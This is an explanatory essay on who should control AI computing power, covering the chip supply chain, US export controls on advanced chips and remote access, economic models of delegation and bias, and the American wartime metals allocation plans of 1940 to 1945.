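# Who should control computing power: central authorities, regional bodies or firms

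## Computing power as something governments control

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of computer chips to carry out calculations. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to train their models and run them for customers, and the most capable models need more of it than most organisations can afford. Governments have started to treat it much like other strategic goods. The United States requires licences for many exports of the most powerful chips, and the United States, Britain and the European Union all fund public computing centres for AI. Under each such policy, someone must decide who gets the hardware, how much of it and on what conditions. The decision-maker can be a single central authority, regional or national bodies beneath or beside it, or the firms that make, sell and run the chips.

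An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor built for AI work. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens and AI researchers adopted around 2010–2012. The usual reference point is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. A data centre is an industrial building that houses thousands of chips and their power supply, cooling and network cables. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and the AI company OpenAI, cites an Amazon machine with 20,000 H100s. A server with eight of these chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so the machine needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

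Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI models doubled roughly every six months after 2010, growing by a factor of about 350 million in thirteen years. The number of calculations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so access to hardware came to determine who could build a leading model. Most AI compute is used to run finished models rather than train them. An older Nvidia estimate put that share at 80 to 90 per cent.

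### From the designer to the user

The chain begins with a designer, which works out the circuits and usually owns no factory. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A foundry then fabricates the chip. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines. A packaging firm, also called an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, joins the processor to its memory and tests the result. Server makers mount the packaged chips in machines, which data-centre operators install. Some operators, such as Meta, keep the capacity for themselves. Cloud operators rent it out over the internet, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business outside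 China. The end user, such as an AI developer, may own no chips and be far from the ones it uses.

American rules reach nearly every link in the chip supply chain, even abroad, because the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the export controls on chips. Its basic tool is the export licence, which permits a particular shipment, re-export or transfer. An end-use control requires a licence based on what an item will be used for or who will use it, not only where it is going. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks require a firm to establish who its customer is, who owns that customer and what the customer will do with the goods.

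The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined all of these in an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Lawyers' summaries show most clearly which firms have which duties. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) covers chip designers, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers foundries and packagers, and the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) covers data centres. The table lists those duties beside some older controls.

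| Link in the chain | Work done there | Where control applies |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of chipmaking machines | Builds lithography and other tools | Export controls on the machines |
| Designer | Works out the circuits | "Approved" or "authorized" status; without it, foundry and packager need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips |
| Foundry and packager | Fabricate, assemble and test | Checks on the designer; a presumption that an advanced chip falls under the controls |
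| Server maker or other exporter | Ships chips and servers | Licence, depending on destination, recipient and use |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Runs the machines and rents them out | KYC checks; a licence to supply certain foreign companies above a set volume |
| User | Trains and runs models | Refusal of access; duties to report very large training runs |

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The November rule therefore applies to "advanced SI semiconductors", where earlier BIS rules used the term "AI". The two terms mean the same thing in law for now, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, and agencies need not reword older regulations.

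### Why hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms

The three technical ingredients of an AI model are compute, data and algorithms (the methods and code that turn data into a working system). Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient on whether outsiders can detect it, whether its holder can keep others from using it, whether it can be measured, and whether few suppliers control it. They rate compute high on all four properties, and data and algorithms high on none.

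Large data centres are hard to hide. A building that uses as much electricity as a town needs permits and a grid connection, and satellites can photograph it. One estimate in the paper is that only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. An owner could still put one underground or inside another factory, and even a good photograph doesn't show what the chips are calculating or whether the work is AI.

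Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable, and capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else. A published algorithm is harder to control because anyone can copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Something similar has happened with the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. A BIS rule of January 2025 put export controls on some weights, but BIS never enforced it. Holland & Knight list the control on weights among the provisions that the November 2026 rule removes, even as it tightens the controls on chips. However, allies and American firms had objected to the earlier rule as a whole, so its repeal is weak evidence about weights in particular.

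An inspector can measure computing power by counting chips, since each model has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth, whereas no comparable measure exists for researchers' talent. So few firms make the chips that a government that can give orders to two or three of them can affect the world's supply. New firms cannot easily weaken that power, because ASML's chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

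The paper derives three uses of control from these properties. *Visibility* means knowing who is developing and running advanced AI; cloud operators might report very large jobs, or an international registry might list every AI chip. *Allocation* means changing who has compute, for example by granting computing time to universities or banning exports. *Enforcement* means responding to a breach. A cloud operator can cut off a customer, and a more speculative scheme would put a digital licence on the chip itself, so that the chip would slow down or stop if the regulator did not renew the licence. The nineteen researchers disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and many of the proposals have not been tried.

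When chips are scarce, allocating them to some buyers can leave less computing power for others. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100, after the Trump administration decided to allow some of them. The H200 uses the same high-bandwidth memory as the newer and faster B200. The institute estimated that if memory makers cannot expand output, every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for American customers, and the United States would lose 1.7 times the processing performance of each H200 it exports. The loss would be smaller if memory makers could produce more.

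### What weakens control

Controlling hardware becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Each year a developer needs fewer operations to reach a given level of performance, so a chip limit that keeps some capability out of reach today will not do so indefinitely. Sastry and colleagues answer that, as long as extra compute brings better models, the frontier will also advance and the best models will come from the few developers with the largest clusters, whom regulators can still find. This answer would be weaker if developers learned to split one training run efficiently across many small sites, or if small specialised models proved dangerous without much compute. Neither had overturned the general picture by May 2025, when Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, still described frontier training as requiring many thousands of advanced chips. They made this judgement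 in passing, without measuring it, and warned that the situation could change.

Rival chip makers matter mainly when they are outside the controlling government's reach. AMD competes with Nvidia, and Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a BIS rule that treats AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200 as equivalents. But both companies are American, so one licensing office can cover them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) explains that in May 2025 BIS warned companies everywhere against using the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips from the Chinese firm Huawei. BIS said that using them risked a breach of US export rules because their makers had probably broken those rules in producing them. The warning suggests that BIS took the Ascend chips seriously as an alternative, but it does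 not prove that they match Nvidia's, and BIS's argument assumes that Chinese designers still relied on technology under American control.

Renting has so far been the most practical way around export controls. The licence requirement applies to shipping a chip, and a company that rents one receives the results of its calculations while the chip stays where it is. By the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and calls the November 2026 rule a significant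 exception to it.

### Counting compute

American export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of binary digits (bits) in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. The same chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which leaves its TPP unchanged, so a seller gains nothing by quoting the speed at another precision. According to the Institute for Progress, both the H100 and the H200 exceed the export-control thresholds for TPP almost tenfold.

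For a group of chips one adds up the scores. Take 12 million TPP, the volume of compute above which the November 2026 rule requires a licence for supplying certain foreign companies:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The technology news site TechCrunch put the figure at about 750, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats it; the small gap is due to rounding. About 95 eight-chip servers would hold 760 H100s and draw about one megawatt. The Amazon machine has 20,000 chips, so 760 is under 4 per cent of its total.

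TPP measures speed, while researchers count the total work of training a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers with a decimal point. At their full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order.

### Four powers

Control of compute covers at least four powers: setting rules, allocating quantities, monitoring use and punishing breaches. In the strict sense, central control means that one authority decides who gets compute, how much and on what conditions. When that authority delegates, it lets another body decide within limits but can still check the decision or take it back. It can delegate some of the four powers and keep the rest.

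A January 2026 rule on exporting H200-class chips to China divides control between the US government and private parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the rule, which replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. The licence conditions in the Federal Register limit a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount of that product it ships to American customers for use in the United States. Private parties do much of the monitoring. The buyer must run know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and a third party in the United States must test the product's performance before export. The government can punish violations by refusing further licences or putting a company on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that face special export restrictions.

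The agency that administers a rule does not always write it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the November 2026 rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), names the Treasury Department and the National Security Council as the bodies that wrote the text and directed the work. WilmerHale takes that attribution as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

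Other divisions exist so far only as proposals. Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud operators enforce limits on large users but not set them, because operators earn money from every customer they admit. For licences built into chips, they suggest that the regulator renew the authorisation and the chip maker run the system. They also describe chips that would start a large training run only after several parties, such as a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, had each signed the request cryptographically. No party could start such a run alone, and any one of them could block it.

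## The case for central, regional and firm-level control

Supporters of central control over compute tend to fear that a single careless office will let chips through to a forbidden buyer, while supporters of regional or private control tend to fear that a distant ministry will send chips to the wrong places and find out too late. Economists who study delegation can compare some of these risks by the same measure, because a decision-maker who lacks information and one who has the wrong aims both end up allocating too many chips or too few.

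### A single authority

An office that sees every order for chips can weigh a sale of H200s to China against the harm to American buyers of B200s, which an official who handles only export licences for China may overlook.

A single authority also prevents what political scientists call forum shopping, the search for a convenient regulator. If ten countries license the same chips and nine refuse a buyer, the buyer can go to the tenth, or rent computing time there, and the nine refusals achieve very little.

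In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) describes a highly centralised option in which one or more governments could run a "Compute Reserve" modelled on a central bank. It would raise or lower the amount of compute on the world market as policymakers thought best. Ball, an American policy researcher, mentions this as a possibility but prefers a very different arrangement.

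Older international bodies offer some evidence on how centralisation works. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, environmental, labour and arms agreements to ask whether one global institution should govern AI. They mention computing hardware only as one thing such an institution might cover. Their cases are agreements among sovereign states, so they are more relevant to an international chip authority than to a national ministry.

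Cihon and colleagues argue that centralising can give an institution more political power. Their main example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. Environmental policy has no comparable central body. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to correct this through the Kigali Amendment. A central body is also easier to take part in than hundreds of separate environmental agreements, whose meetings and reports strain the staff of poorer countries most.

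One argument against a central body is that international agreement can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. If the compute used in notable training runs kept doubling every six months, as it did after 2010, it would grow more than 30,000-fold in 91 months. A treaty that took that long to negotiate could easily cover machines that were no longer in use.

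Cihon and colleagues also describe central bodies as brittle. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own rule-making in the 1990s, and critics accused the World Health Organization of giving companies undue influence over its response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. A central body gives lobbyists a single place to go, but many parallel bodies may also suit powerful lobbyists, who can afford to send people to every meeting when their opponents cannot.

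Finally, strict rules drive members away. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected the US Senate to reject a demanding treaty, so they wrote one with few legal obligations, which the president could join without the Senate's approval. The weaker terms applied to every other country too, and the United States left anyway. This problem may be milder for chips, because so few countries host the essential suppliers that a small group could set strict rules and still cover most of the supply. But countries outside the group would then have a strong reason to make their own chips.

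Cihon and colleagues do not take a side. They think a well-designed central body could work, and they suggest expiry dates and regular renegotiation to keep it adaptable. But they think a badly designed one that governments cannot get rid of would be worse than none. They also warn that the obstacle may be geopolitical, because a new institution will not make the leading powers want limits if they do not already.

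### Regional bodies

Officials in a province or member country know things that a central ministry would have to ask about, such as whether the local grid can supply another data centre or which university has the staff to use one. Regions can also try different rules at the same time. If one region makes a mistake, the damage is smaller than that of a national mistake, and other regions can learn from it. When several authorities share the power to allocate compute, no single office can cut off a company, a university or a political opponent everywhere at once.

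Much of the theory behind this position comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics. She studied irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and groundwater basins that their own users managed, some of them for centuries. She found that users could often make and enforce their own rules, although many economists had assumed that such resources would collapse without government control or private ownership. In the arrangements that lasted, most people affected by the rules could help to change them, monitors answered to the users, penalties started small, and local bodies fitted inside larger ones. Ostrom called systems with many overlapping centres of authority "polycentric". *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her work to data, models and compute.

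Compute only partly fits Ostrom's theory, which concerns resources that one person's use depletes and that are hard to keep others from using. Computing time is depleted by use, but whoever holds a chip can easily shut other people out. For most would-be users, the practical difficulty is that somebody else owns the chips. Shared management therefore suits compute that the public has already paid for. Garrido-Merchán's examples are the US National AI Research Resource and the European EuroHPC programme, both of which pool publicly funded machines. He names the shortage of compute as one of the main obstacles to doing more.

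Defenders of central control reply that regions will undercut each other. A province that wants a data centre has a reason to scrutinise its owner less than competing provinces do. Cihon and colleagues give an international example of forum shopping that favoured richer countries. Developing countries wanted the United Nations trade conference, UNCTAD, to deal with intellectual property in trade. Richer countries overrode their protests and moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO.

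However, having a choice of forum can also break a deadlock. When talks on landmines stalled under an existing UN weapons convention, campaigners and some governments started separate talks that produced the Ottawa Treaty, which banned anti-personnel mines. Some scholars believe a US-led partnership on clean development in Asia and the Pacific helped climate policy in a similar way by drawing non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Separate bodies also sometimes merge on their own. The GATT and many regional trade treaties came together in the WTO, but that took decades, which would be slow for a common policy on chips.

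### Firms and private regulators

The argument for leaving decisions to firms rests on technical knowledge and speed. A chip designer knows what its product can do, and a cloud operator can see which customer is using ten thousand processors today. Officials learn these things later, usually from the firms.

Ball develops this into a case against any central government regulator of AI. He draws on public choice economics, which treats officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with interests of their own. He worries about other groups influencing the regulator at least as much as he worries about AI companies doing so, which is the more familiar concern. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may lose income to AI, and a single powerful office would give each of them a place to lobby for delays, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work. He thinks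 elected legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open.

Ball's practical objections concern money, technology and trust. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and he doubts that anyone can oversee AI well without using it. When he wrote in April 2025, BIS's chip controls had bipartisan support, but the agency had old computer systems and too little funding, and its budget might be cut further. Developers may also hesitate to give sensitive information to an agency that could use it against them. A supporter of central control could accept the point about BIS and conclude that Congress should pay for a better agency. Ball answers that Congress already had every reason to do so and had not.

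Ball proposes a market in regulators instead. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. An AI developer could choose one, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers that did not opt in would stay under ordinary liability law. Ball expects competition to keep costs down and let the private bodies try new methods, including using AI to monitor AI.

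The danger is that developers would all pick the most lenient regulator. Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence. Every developer that regulator had certified would then lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong, so each developer would have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. He admits that this is a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. If one regulator had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would immediately expose all those developers to lawsuits, and the commission might well look for excuses not to do it. The private regulators would also need experts who have worked for, or own shares in, the companies they audit. Ball suggests making these experts sell such shares and limiting how many staff may come from the industry.

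Ball's proposal covers AI software developers, and he doubts that controlling hardware could do the same job inside the United States. Export controls are meant to deny compute to rivals, and he thinks it would be senseless for a country to deny it to its own economy. A chip could in principle check whether its user was doing something harmful, but Ball thinks this would be at best a government-mandated security flaw and at worst a way to monitor all AI computing. It might also push users towards an underground market. He does accept offering data centres easier permits if they meet strict cybersecurity standards, as the one domestic use of compute policy.

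These objections are strongest against surveillance built into the chip. They are weaker against a registry of chips or a duty to report very large jobs, since neither requires the government to deny anyone compute or to inspect the calculations. If a government relies on cloud operators for such tasks, their interest in keeping customers biases them. The government then has to decide how much of that bias to accept in exchange for the firms' knowledge.

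### How much bias is tolerable

Suppose a government must decide how many chips to give a regional computing centre. The centre's need is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 12,000. The region knows the exact need, but the government knows only the range. The region always wants more chips than it needs, by a fixed number called its bias, *b*.

If the government decides by itself, its best choice is the average, 6,000 chips. It will usually be wrong. Economists measure the cost by squaring the error, so that large mistakes count for much more than small ones. The government's expected squared error is the variance of the need, σ², which for equally likely values is the range squared and divided by 12:

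σ² = 12,000² ÷ 12 = 12,000,000, so σ ≈ 3,464 chips

If the region decides, it always takes *b* chips too many, so the squared error is *b*². The government therefore does better to delegate when *b*² is smaller than σ², the expected squared error of its own guess. Here that means a bias below about 3,464 chips, so delegating to a region that always takes 2,000 too many is better than guessing.

The government could also ask the region for advice and then decide for itself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with full delegation. The region has a reason to exaggerate its need, and the government knows it. We can work out how much the region can credibly say from the standard model, set out in *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov, 2011). With a bias of 2,000 chips, the region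 can convey only whether its need is above or below 2,000. The government provides 1,000 chips if the answer is "below" and 7,000 if it is "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. A region that needs exactly 2,000 would like 4,000, which is equally far from both amounts, so it gains nothing by lying. Any finer report would tempt the region to exaggerate, and the government would stop believing it.

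The table compares the three arrangements. Each entry is the typical error in chips, meaning the square root of the expected squared error.

| Region's bias | Region decides | Region advises, government decides | Government decides without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,464 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,646 | 3,464 |
| 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,464 | 3,464 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,464 | 3,464 |

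If the bias exceeds a quarter of the range, or 3,000 chips, advice conveys no information. Whenever advice is useful in this example, delegation is better. Dessein's general result is that a centre should prefer delegating to taking advice unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the centre's uncertainty. In some cases the centre does best by handing the decision to an intermediary.

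Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the centre worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme, because a delegate who expects a veto shapes its proposals to avoid one, and some of its information is lost. This is a problem for governments, which nearly always keep the right to overrule when they delegate. They may have good reasons, such as their duty to answer to a legislature, but the model suggests that they lose information by keeping this right even if they never use it.

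These results assume that the region knows its need perfectly, the government knows the size of the bias, nobody can pay anybody to behave differently, and a surplus of 2,000 chips does as much damage as a shortage of 2,000. They also assume that there is only one region. If ten regions each take 2,000 chips too many, they need 20,000 extra chips that may not exist, which is the problem that supporters of central control have in mind.

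### When the assumptions fail

A delegate often has to spend money to find out what is needed. In a preliminary draft, Argenziano and colleagues let the adviser choose how much to investigate and found that taking advice then often works better than delegating. The centre can threaten to ignore a poorly researched report, so the adviser investigates more thoroughly. In their calculations, the centre should take advice when the adviser's bias is low and do its own research when it is high. Delegation is best only over a fairly small range in between. Dessein's result is therefore most useful where the delegate already has the information as a by-product of its work, as a cloud operator does when it bills a customer.

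The government may also have no idea which needs are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a government that knows only the range of possible needs and wants to keep its worst possible error small. If it has to choose a fixed rule, it should let the delegate decide as long as the bias is at most half the range, or 6,000 chips in the example above. Otherwise it should fix the allocation at the midpoint. The limit is higher than 3,464 because the government now compares the bias with its own worst error, 6,000 chips, rather than its typical error.

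He and colleagues found that the centre can do better still if it leaves part of the rule to chance. The best rule always offers a modest default amount and forbids the amounts just above it. It may also allow a range of larger amounts, whose limits the centre draws at random. A region with a small need takes the default, because the next amount on offer is far more than it wants. With a bias of 6,000 chips, their formula gives a default of about 4,900 chips and cuts the worst-case error from 6,000 to about 4,900. With a bias of 2,000, the error falls by fewer than ten chips. A ministry might struggle to defend drawing lots for computing time, but the fixed part of the rule is familiar, with a standard grant for everyone and a much larger one for applicants with an exceptional case.

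A government can also try to reduce the bias. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) lists training, screening, internal controls and compliance staff among the ways to bring a delegate's choices closer to the centre's wishes. These measures cost money, so the government has to weigh the cost against the resulting drop in error.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but will seldom do so if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. A licensing office that relies on the exporter's own account of a customer has formal authority over the sale, while the exporter has much of the real authority. If the office investigated every case itself, it would overrule the exporter more often, and the exporter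 would have less reason to bring it good information.

*Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models superiors and subordinates who enjoy making decisions. The subordinates make biased choices, and the superiors may keep decisions for themselves even when they lack the information to make them well. A government that refuses to delegate may therefore not have weighed its own lack of information against the delegate's bias.

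### Several regions under one centre

Regions often have to coordinate their decisions, for instance when they share a power grid or want their data centres to run the same software, but this may not require central control. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), examined a company whose division managers each know their own local conditions and favour their own division. They found that decentralisation can be better even when coordination is extremely important. As the need to coordinate grows, the managers communicate more honestly with each other, because each wants to match what the other will do. Their reports to headquarters get worse, because each tries to pull the common decision towards his or her own division. A Kellogg Insight article of the same title, written for general readers, adds that the choice depends on how strongly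 each manager favours his or her own division. Regions that badly want each other's chips are unlikely to communicate as honestly as these managers.

A centre with several regions beneath it can also learn by comparing them. The economists Eric Maskin, Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu studied this advantage by comparing regional hierarchies, in which each unit runs all the industries in one territory, with functional hierarchies, in which each unit runs one industry across the whole country, as a ministry of steel does. In both, the centre sees results and has to judge whether a manager worked well or was lucky. If the same luck affects two units, the centre can use one unit's results to correct its judgement of the other.

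How much it helps to compare units depends on the correlation between their luck, ρ. In the simplest statistical case, the comparison leaves a share of 1 − ρ² of the variation due to luck unexplained. Suppose two provinces build data centres during a world shortage of chips, and their luck has a correlation of 0.9. Only 19 per cent of the variation due to luck remains, so a province that falls far behind probably has a worse manager. A ministry for chips and a ministry for electricity might have a correlation of 0.3, which would leave 91 per cent. Regional hierarchies are therefore easier to supervise when regions resemble each other more than industries do. The Soviet Union's switch from industrial ministries to regional councils in 1957 later allowed economists to test this idea.

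Comparing provinces' results has a weakness for compute. If provinces draw on the same fixed stock of chips, one can improve its results by taking chips from another, and the centre would then reward skill at acquiring hardware.

### Outsiders and penalties

The example so far counts only the government's error in meeting the region's need. It leaves out the harm that the region's use of its chips may do to people elsewhere, for example if a local developer trains a model that criminals use against foreign banks. A government that cares about those people will want to allocate fewer chips at every level of need, so the region's bias is larger when measured from this lower target.

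Suppose the region with a bias of 2,000 chips should get 1,500 fewer than it needs for its own purposes because of the harm to outsiders. Its bias is then 3,500, just above the limit of 3,464, and the government should no longer delegate. Harm to outsiders is thus a reason to give control to the authority whose responsibilities extend furthest. But it supports choosing a national ministry over a province only if the ministry takes those outsiders into account, and it may not when they live abroad. Ball's scheme has a similar gap. He wants developers to prevent harm to third parties, but his legal shield would stop many victims of misuse from suing the developer, so they would depend on the private regulator's standards.

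All three positions also need some way of dealing with cheats. For someone who cares only about money, breaking a rule doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a reseller can make an extra $5 million by diverting a shipment of servers to a forbidden buyer, and keeps the money even if caught. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make diversion unprofitable on average. If better inspections raise the chance to 25 per cent, a penalty just above $20 million is enough. A government can therefore, to some extent, choose between watching more closely and punishing more harshly.

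When a government delegates oversight, the delegate may control the chance that a violation is detected. A cloud operator that would lose a profitable customer by checking it closely has a reason not to. The government then needs to inspect the operator and set a penalty for lax checks that exceeds what the operator earns from the customer. Supervising the operator this closely uses up some of the effort that delegation was supposed to save.

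Large penalties also don't deter people who can't pay them. If the reseller is a shell company with $2 million in the bank, no fine will deter it from pursuing a $5 million gain, even if it is certain to be caught. The government has to stop such a company from getting the chips, or make a richer firm further up the supply chain liable for what its customers do.

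## American wartime metals, 1940–1945

During the Second World War the US government twice changed how it divided scarce steel, copper and aluminium among the makers of tanks, ships and aircraft. At first, military buyers and their contractors ranked orders by urgency, and the mills worked down the list. In 1942 officials in Washington tried to decide what each large firm could buy. From 1943 they set a total amount of metal for each agency and let the agencies and their contractors divide it. The supply of metal and the demands of the war also kept changing, so it is hard to judge the systems by output alone.

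Bernard Baruch, who had run industrial mobilisation in the First World War, wanted one powerful bureau under one executive. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) recounts that President Roosevelt resisted, insisting he needed no "Poobah, Czar, or Akoond of Swat". But in January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, he created a War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a former purchasing executive at the retailer Sears. Nelson soon let the Army and Navy place munitions orders without the Board's approval, because his staff could not have assessed so many contracts. The Board therefore had to control production mainly through materials.

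### Priority ratings

Government agencies gave each contract a rating, made up of a letter and a number. An A-1 order went ahead of an A-2 order, and so on down to A-10, followed by the B and C grades. Prime contractors, the firms that dealt directly with the government, could rate their own orders to subcontractors. In theory, these ratings matched that of the main contract.

Officials could avoid blame for delays by rating a contract A-1, so A-1 ratings multiplied. Contractors did the same with orders to their suppliers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe this "priorities inflation", which soon reduced an A-1 rating to little more than permission to look for materials. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ones. The scale eventually settled at AAA to A-4, mostly because metal had become plentiful.

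Ratings also did not limit how much could be ordered. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel a month and receives A-1 orders for 160 tons. It fills the oldest orders first, and the other 60 tons wait even if they are more urgent. Machine parts were still rated after metals no longer were. *Full Tide of War*, part of the federal Bureau of the Budget's official history, describes how the Navy might therefore receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the Army waited for parts it needed at once.

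In January 1942 the Board added up the military's production programmes for the year and got about $60 billion, against an estimated capacity of $40 billion. Industry beat the estimate by 10 per cent but still fell far short of the programmes. That summer and autumn, scores of production lines closed for short periods because materials had stopped arriving. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for another 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines.

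Ratings were still useful for settling conflicts between two orders. An August 1943 U.S. Naval Institute article gave the example of a factory making valves for both destroyer escorts and synthetic rubber plants. Even if both programmes were perfectly scheduled, someone had to decide whose valves to make first. According to the article, without ratings, priority would go to whoever argued loudest.

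### The Production Requirements Plan

The Board's first replacement, the Production Requirements Plan, moved these decisions to Washington. Each manufacturer reported its contracts, their ratings and its stocks of raw materials, and the Board told it how much of each material it could buy and which ratings to use. The plan began as a voluntary experiment in late 1941 and became compulsory for about 10,000 of the larger war contractors in October 1942.

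Contractors could no longer freely hand out ratings for raw materials, and the Board could add up the reports to compare national supply with demand. The reports also revealed large excess stocks. But the plan covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals. If each of 10,000 firms had needed 20 of these materials, the Board would have had to make 200,000 decisions every quarter. Each decision would have depended on production schedules that the firm understood better than the Board did.

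A post-war study that Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite blames the plan's troubles on too small a staff, too little time to organise, and opponents inside the Board. Some large industrialists and the Army's supply organisation called the plan unworkable. Time magazine wrote that it had strangled in its own red tape.

The plan had been compulsory for about a month when the Board announced a replacement. The Army, one of the plan's chief critics, gained power under the new system. The episode is good evidence that an understaffed office cannot quickly take over thousands of firms' purchasing decisions, but weaker evidence about what a larger office with several years of records could have done.

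### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the Board from the Army-Navy Munitions Board in September 1942, designed the successor. He had to reconcile several proposals. A Board committee had just returned from Britain and recommended its system of steel allocation. A group of automotive engineers wanted to give each prime contractor warrants for the materials its contracts required, and the armed services wanted a fixed percentage of each material for every major agency. According to *Full Tide of War*, Eberstadt brought these groups together behind locked doors, along with British advisers flown over for the purpose, and reached a compromise.

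The Controlled Materials Plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Eberstadt expected the rest of the economy to follow, since an agency that could not get steel for a tank would also stop ordering its engine. The Board announced the plan on 2 November 1942, ran it on a trial basis from April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. It worked as follows:

1. Contractors listed the metal in one unit of each product, including subcontracted parts and the metal lost as scrap. For a six-cylinder engine with two rings on each piston, for example, the list covered 12 rings. Contractors could also have to state how many months before completion they needed the metal.
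2. Each "claimant agency" used these lists to estimate the metal its whole programme required and sent the total to the Board. The Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships, were among the seven original claimants. By 1944 there were 13.
3. The Board's Requirements Committee compared the requests with the expected supply and allotted each agency an amount of each metal.
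4. The agency cut its programme to fit and divided its allotment among its prime contractors. Each share carried an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, that showed the programme and the month.
5. The prime contractors kept what they needed for their own purchases of metal and passed the rest to subcontractors, who did the same with their suppliers.
6. The last firm in the chain placed its order with a mill under the allotment number. The mill honoured it and reported its shipments to the Board.

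Anyone who cheated committed a crime and risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

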